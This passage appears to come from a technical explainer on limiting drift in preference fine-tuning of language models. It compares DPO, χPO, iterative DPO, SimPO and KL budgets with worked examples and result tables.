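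The new link comes from adding the χ² divergence to the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. Up to constants, the χ² divergence is the average of z over the trained model's responses, and the KL is the average of log z. If the trained model writes a response a million times as often as the reference does, each sample of that response contributes 13.8 to the KL average and a million to the χ² average.

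If rewards lie between 0 and R, exact RLHF can make a response up to e^(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference, while the χPO penalty limits this ratio to 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 for RLHF and 11 for χPO. The KL is the average log of this ratio, so the exact χPO solution has a KL of at most log(1 + R/β), or 2.4 nats here.

In the example with the rare bad response, the same false reward then does much less damage:

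| β | DPO: share of bad response | DPO: true reward | χPO: share of bad response | χPO: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.42 | 1.7% | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 2.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | below 0.01 | 5.1% | 0.47 |

Always writing the safe response would earn 0.5. DPO does slightly better than χPO at β = 0.2, where χPO's stronger penalty limits a useful change, but no DPO setting matches χPO at β = 0.1 or 0.05.

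The guarantee for χPO is also stronger than the one for DPO. DPO needs data that cover every policy it might return. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO competes with any policy that the reference covers well. Leaving out constants, if ε² is the mean squared error of the learned reward differences on reference data and C is the average of z under the policy used for comparison, the shortfall in reward is at most about

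ε·√C + β·C + ε²/β.

The second term is the performance lost to too much caution, and the third is the performance lost to overoptimization. A β proportional to ε/√C balances them, so developers with more data can use a smaller β.

The proof assumes that implicit rewards stay within a fixed range for every response and every policy the model could represent. The guarantee depends heavily on this assumption. In the example where nobody compared C, the χPO loss at β = 1 reaches its minimum both when A, B and C have probabilities of 0.64, 0.36 and almost zero and when they have probabilities of 0.34, 0.16 and 0.5. The second policy still has a KL of about 45 nats. The assumption rules it out because its implicit reward for C is astronomically large. Huang and colleagues suggest enforcing the range by capping implicit rewards, but the cap in their loss applies only to dataset pairs. So for a real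 language model, the theorem gives a reason to expect good behavior but doesn't prove it.

They tested χPO on TL;DR with a 1B Pythia model and had GPT-4o judge the win rates:

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
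| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At its usual setting, one epoch at β = 0.05, DPO did as well as χPO within the error. χPO did better when training ran too long or β was too small. It also had a much lower KL than DPO at the same β, partly because a given β penalizes large ratios far more in χPO. The results so far show that χPO is less sensitive to a badly chosen β, but a sweep comparing the two at equal KL is needed to show whether it also performs better at a given KL.

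### Collecting new pairs from the current model

The most expensive option is to label new responses as the model changes, as in the repeated DPO rounds that Kim and colleagues analyze. Their version always computes the log-ratios against the original reference, not the model from the previous round.

New pairs keep the KL down because they include responses the model has drifted toward. Suppose the model has started to write C, the response with a reference probability of 10^(−40), in 1% of its samples. A batch of 500 pairs will contain about ten copies of C. If a labeler prefers A to C, the margin on that pair is about −87 nats, and the loss at β = 1 is about 87, compared with 0.69 for an untrained pair. The update pushes C's probability down hard. If the developer had replaced the reference with the current model, C's log-ratio would be zero and the update would lose nearly all of this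 force.

A response too rare to show up in the batch adds little to the KL. If the model writes C once in 10,000 samples, C probably won't be in the batch, but it adds only 0.008 nats.

According to Kim and colleagues' theory, each round brings the model closer to the exact RLHF solution, so the KL approaches its nominal value. The measured effect is less consistent. In *REBEL*, iterative DPO had less than half the KL of ordinary DPO for the 2.8B model but about the same KL for the 1.4B model.

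The main obstacle to collecting new preference pairs is that human labeling takes time. Developers usually use an AI labeler instead, but Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on the same one can lead to overfitting. New pairs protect the model only from drift that the labeler rates as bad. If it rates an odd habit highly, every round will strengthen that habit.

### What a bounded KL guarantees

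All these methods aim to limit the KL, but a limit on the KL is not a limit on harm. Suppose the reference shows some behavior with probability q. A model with a KL of K nats can show it with probability p as long as

p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ K.

The table gives the largest p that satisfies this for three values of q.

| KL (nats) | q = 1 in 1,000 | q = 1 in a million | q = 10^(−40) |
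|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 39% | 18% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 11% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 33% |

If a policy's KL from the reference is 2 nats, a failure that occurs in one in a million of the reference's responses could occur in almost one in five of the policy's. This is why Huang and colleagues call KL regularization too weak. In their four-response example, the DPO policy at β = 0.1 is worse than the reference even though its KL is only 2.7 nats.

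A χ² budget would limit such failures far more tightly. A model that keeps only the best tenth of the reference's responses has a KL of 2.3 nats and an average z of 10. A KL budget of 2.3 nats would also let the one-in-a-million failure reach 20%, but a budget of 10 on the average z would hold it to 0.3%. Developers can measure the KL, but they can't check a χ² budget by sampling, because a few responses with enormous ratios dominate the average.

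A KL budget limits how far the average of any bounded quantity can move from its value under the reference model. *ARES* uses this to argue that a KL budget caps how much longer a model's reasoning can become. The limit is useful for quantities that are regularly seen in the reference model's outputs, such as response length or the rate of a common error. At the KLs that DPO models reach, it puts almost no constraint on rare and serious failures. Developers who worry about a specific failure should test for it directly.

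A tight budget also limits how much DPO can improve a model, because DPO improves a model only by moving it. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that anchoring to the reference weakens the training signal on some pairs. Suppose the reference makes the rejected response e^40 times as likely as the preferred one. After training at β = 0.1 raises the margin by 30 nats, the signal on that pair is only 5% of its maximum, although the model still makes the rejected response 22,000 times as likely. Lee and colleagues report better results on chatbot benchmarks from relaxing the KL penalty separately for each pair, which suggests that a single strict penalty prevents some useful changes.

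SimPO removes the reference model from the loss. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses, with a fixed target for the gap between them. Training still starts from the reference model and stops after a limited number of steps, which helps keep the trained model close to it.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this by removing the reference from both the logistic and the squared loss, without SimPO's length normalization. This changed the final margin only from 73.2 to 72.9 nats with the logistic loss and from 4.7 to 4.9 nats with the squared loss. Keeping the reference gave slightly but consistently better summaries with the squared loss, while both versions collapsed with the logistic loss. The shape of the loss therefore mattered much more than whether it contained the reference. The margins were measured on dataset pairs, so we can't infer from them that the two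 versions had the same KL.

### Choosing a method

For most fine-tuning runs, measuring the KL at several checkpoints should come first, because confirming that any other method worked requires that measurement.

| Situation | Method | Extra cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run with some checkpoints inside the budget | Keep the best checkpoint within the budget | A few hundred samples per checkpoint | Some pairs remain underfitted |
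| Quality is still rising when the KL reaches the budget | HyPO, with λ adjusted toward the budget | Generation at every step | A fixed λ can miss the budget |
| No generation possible during training | Squared loss, or DPO with a supervised term | Little or none, plus one set of reference samples for the supervised term | Neither limits the reverse KL |
| Long training, or no chance to tune β | χPO | A small change to the loss | Uncompared responses can still gain probability |
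| Cheap and trustworthy labels | New pairs each round, with the original reference | Generation and labeling | The labeler's mistakes accumulate |
| A rare failure would be serious | Any of these, plus direct tests for the failure | Targeted prompts and review | Tests miss failures that nobody anticipated |
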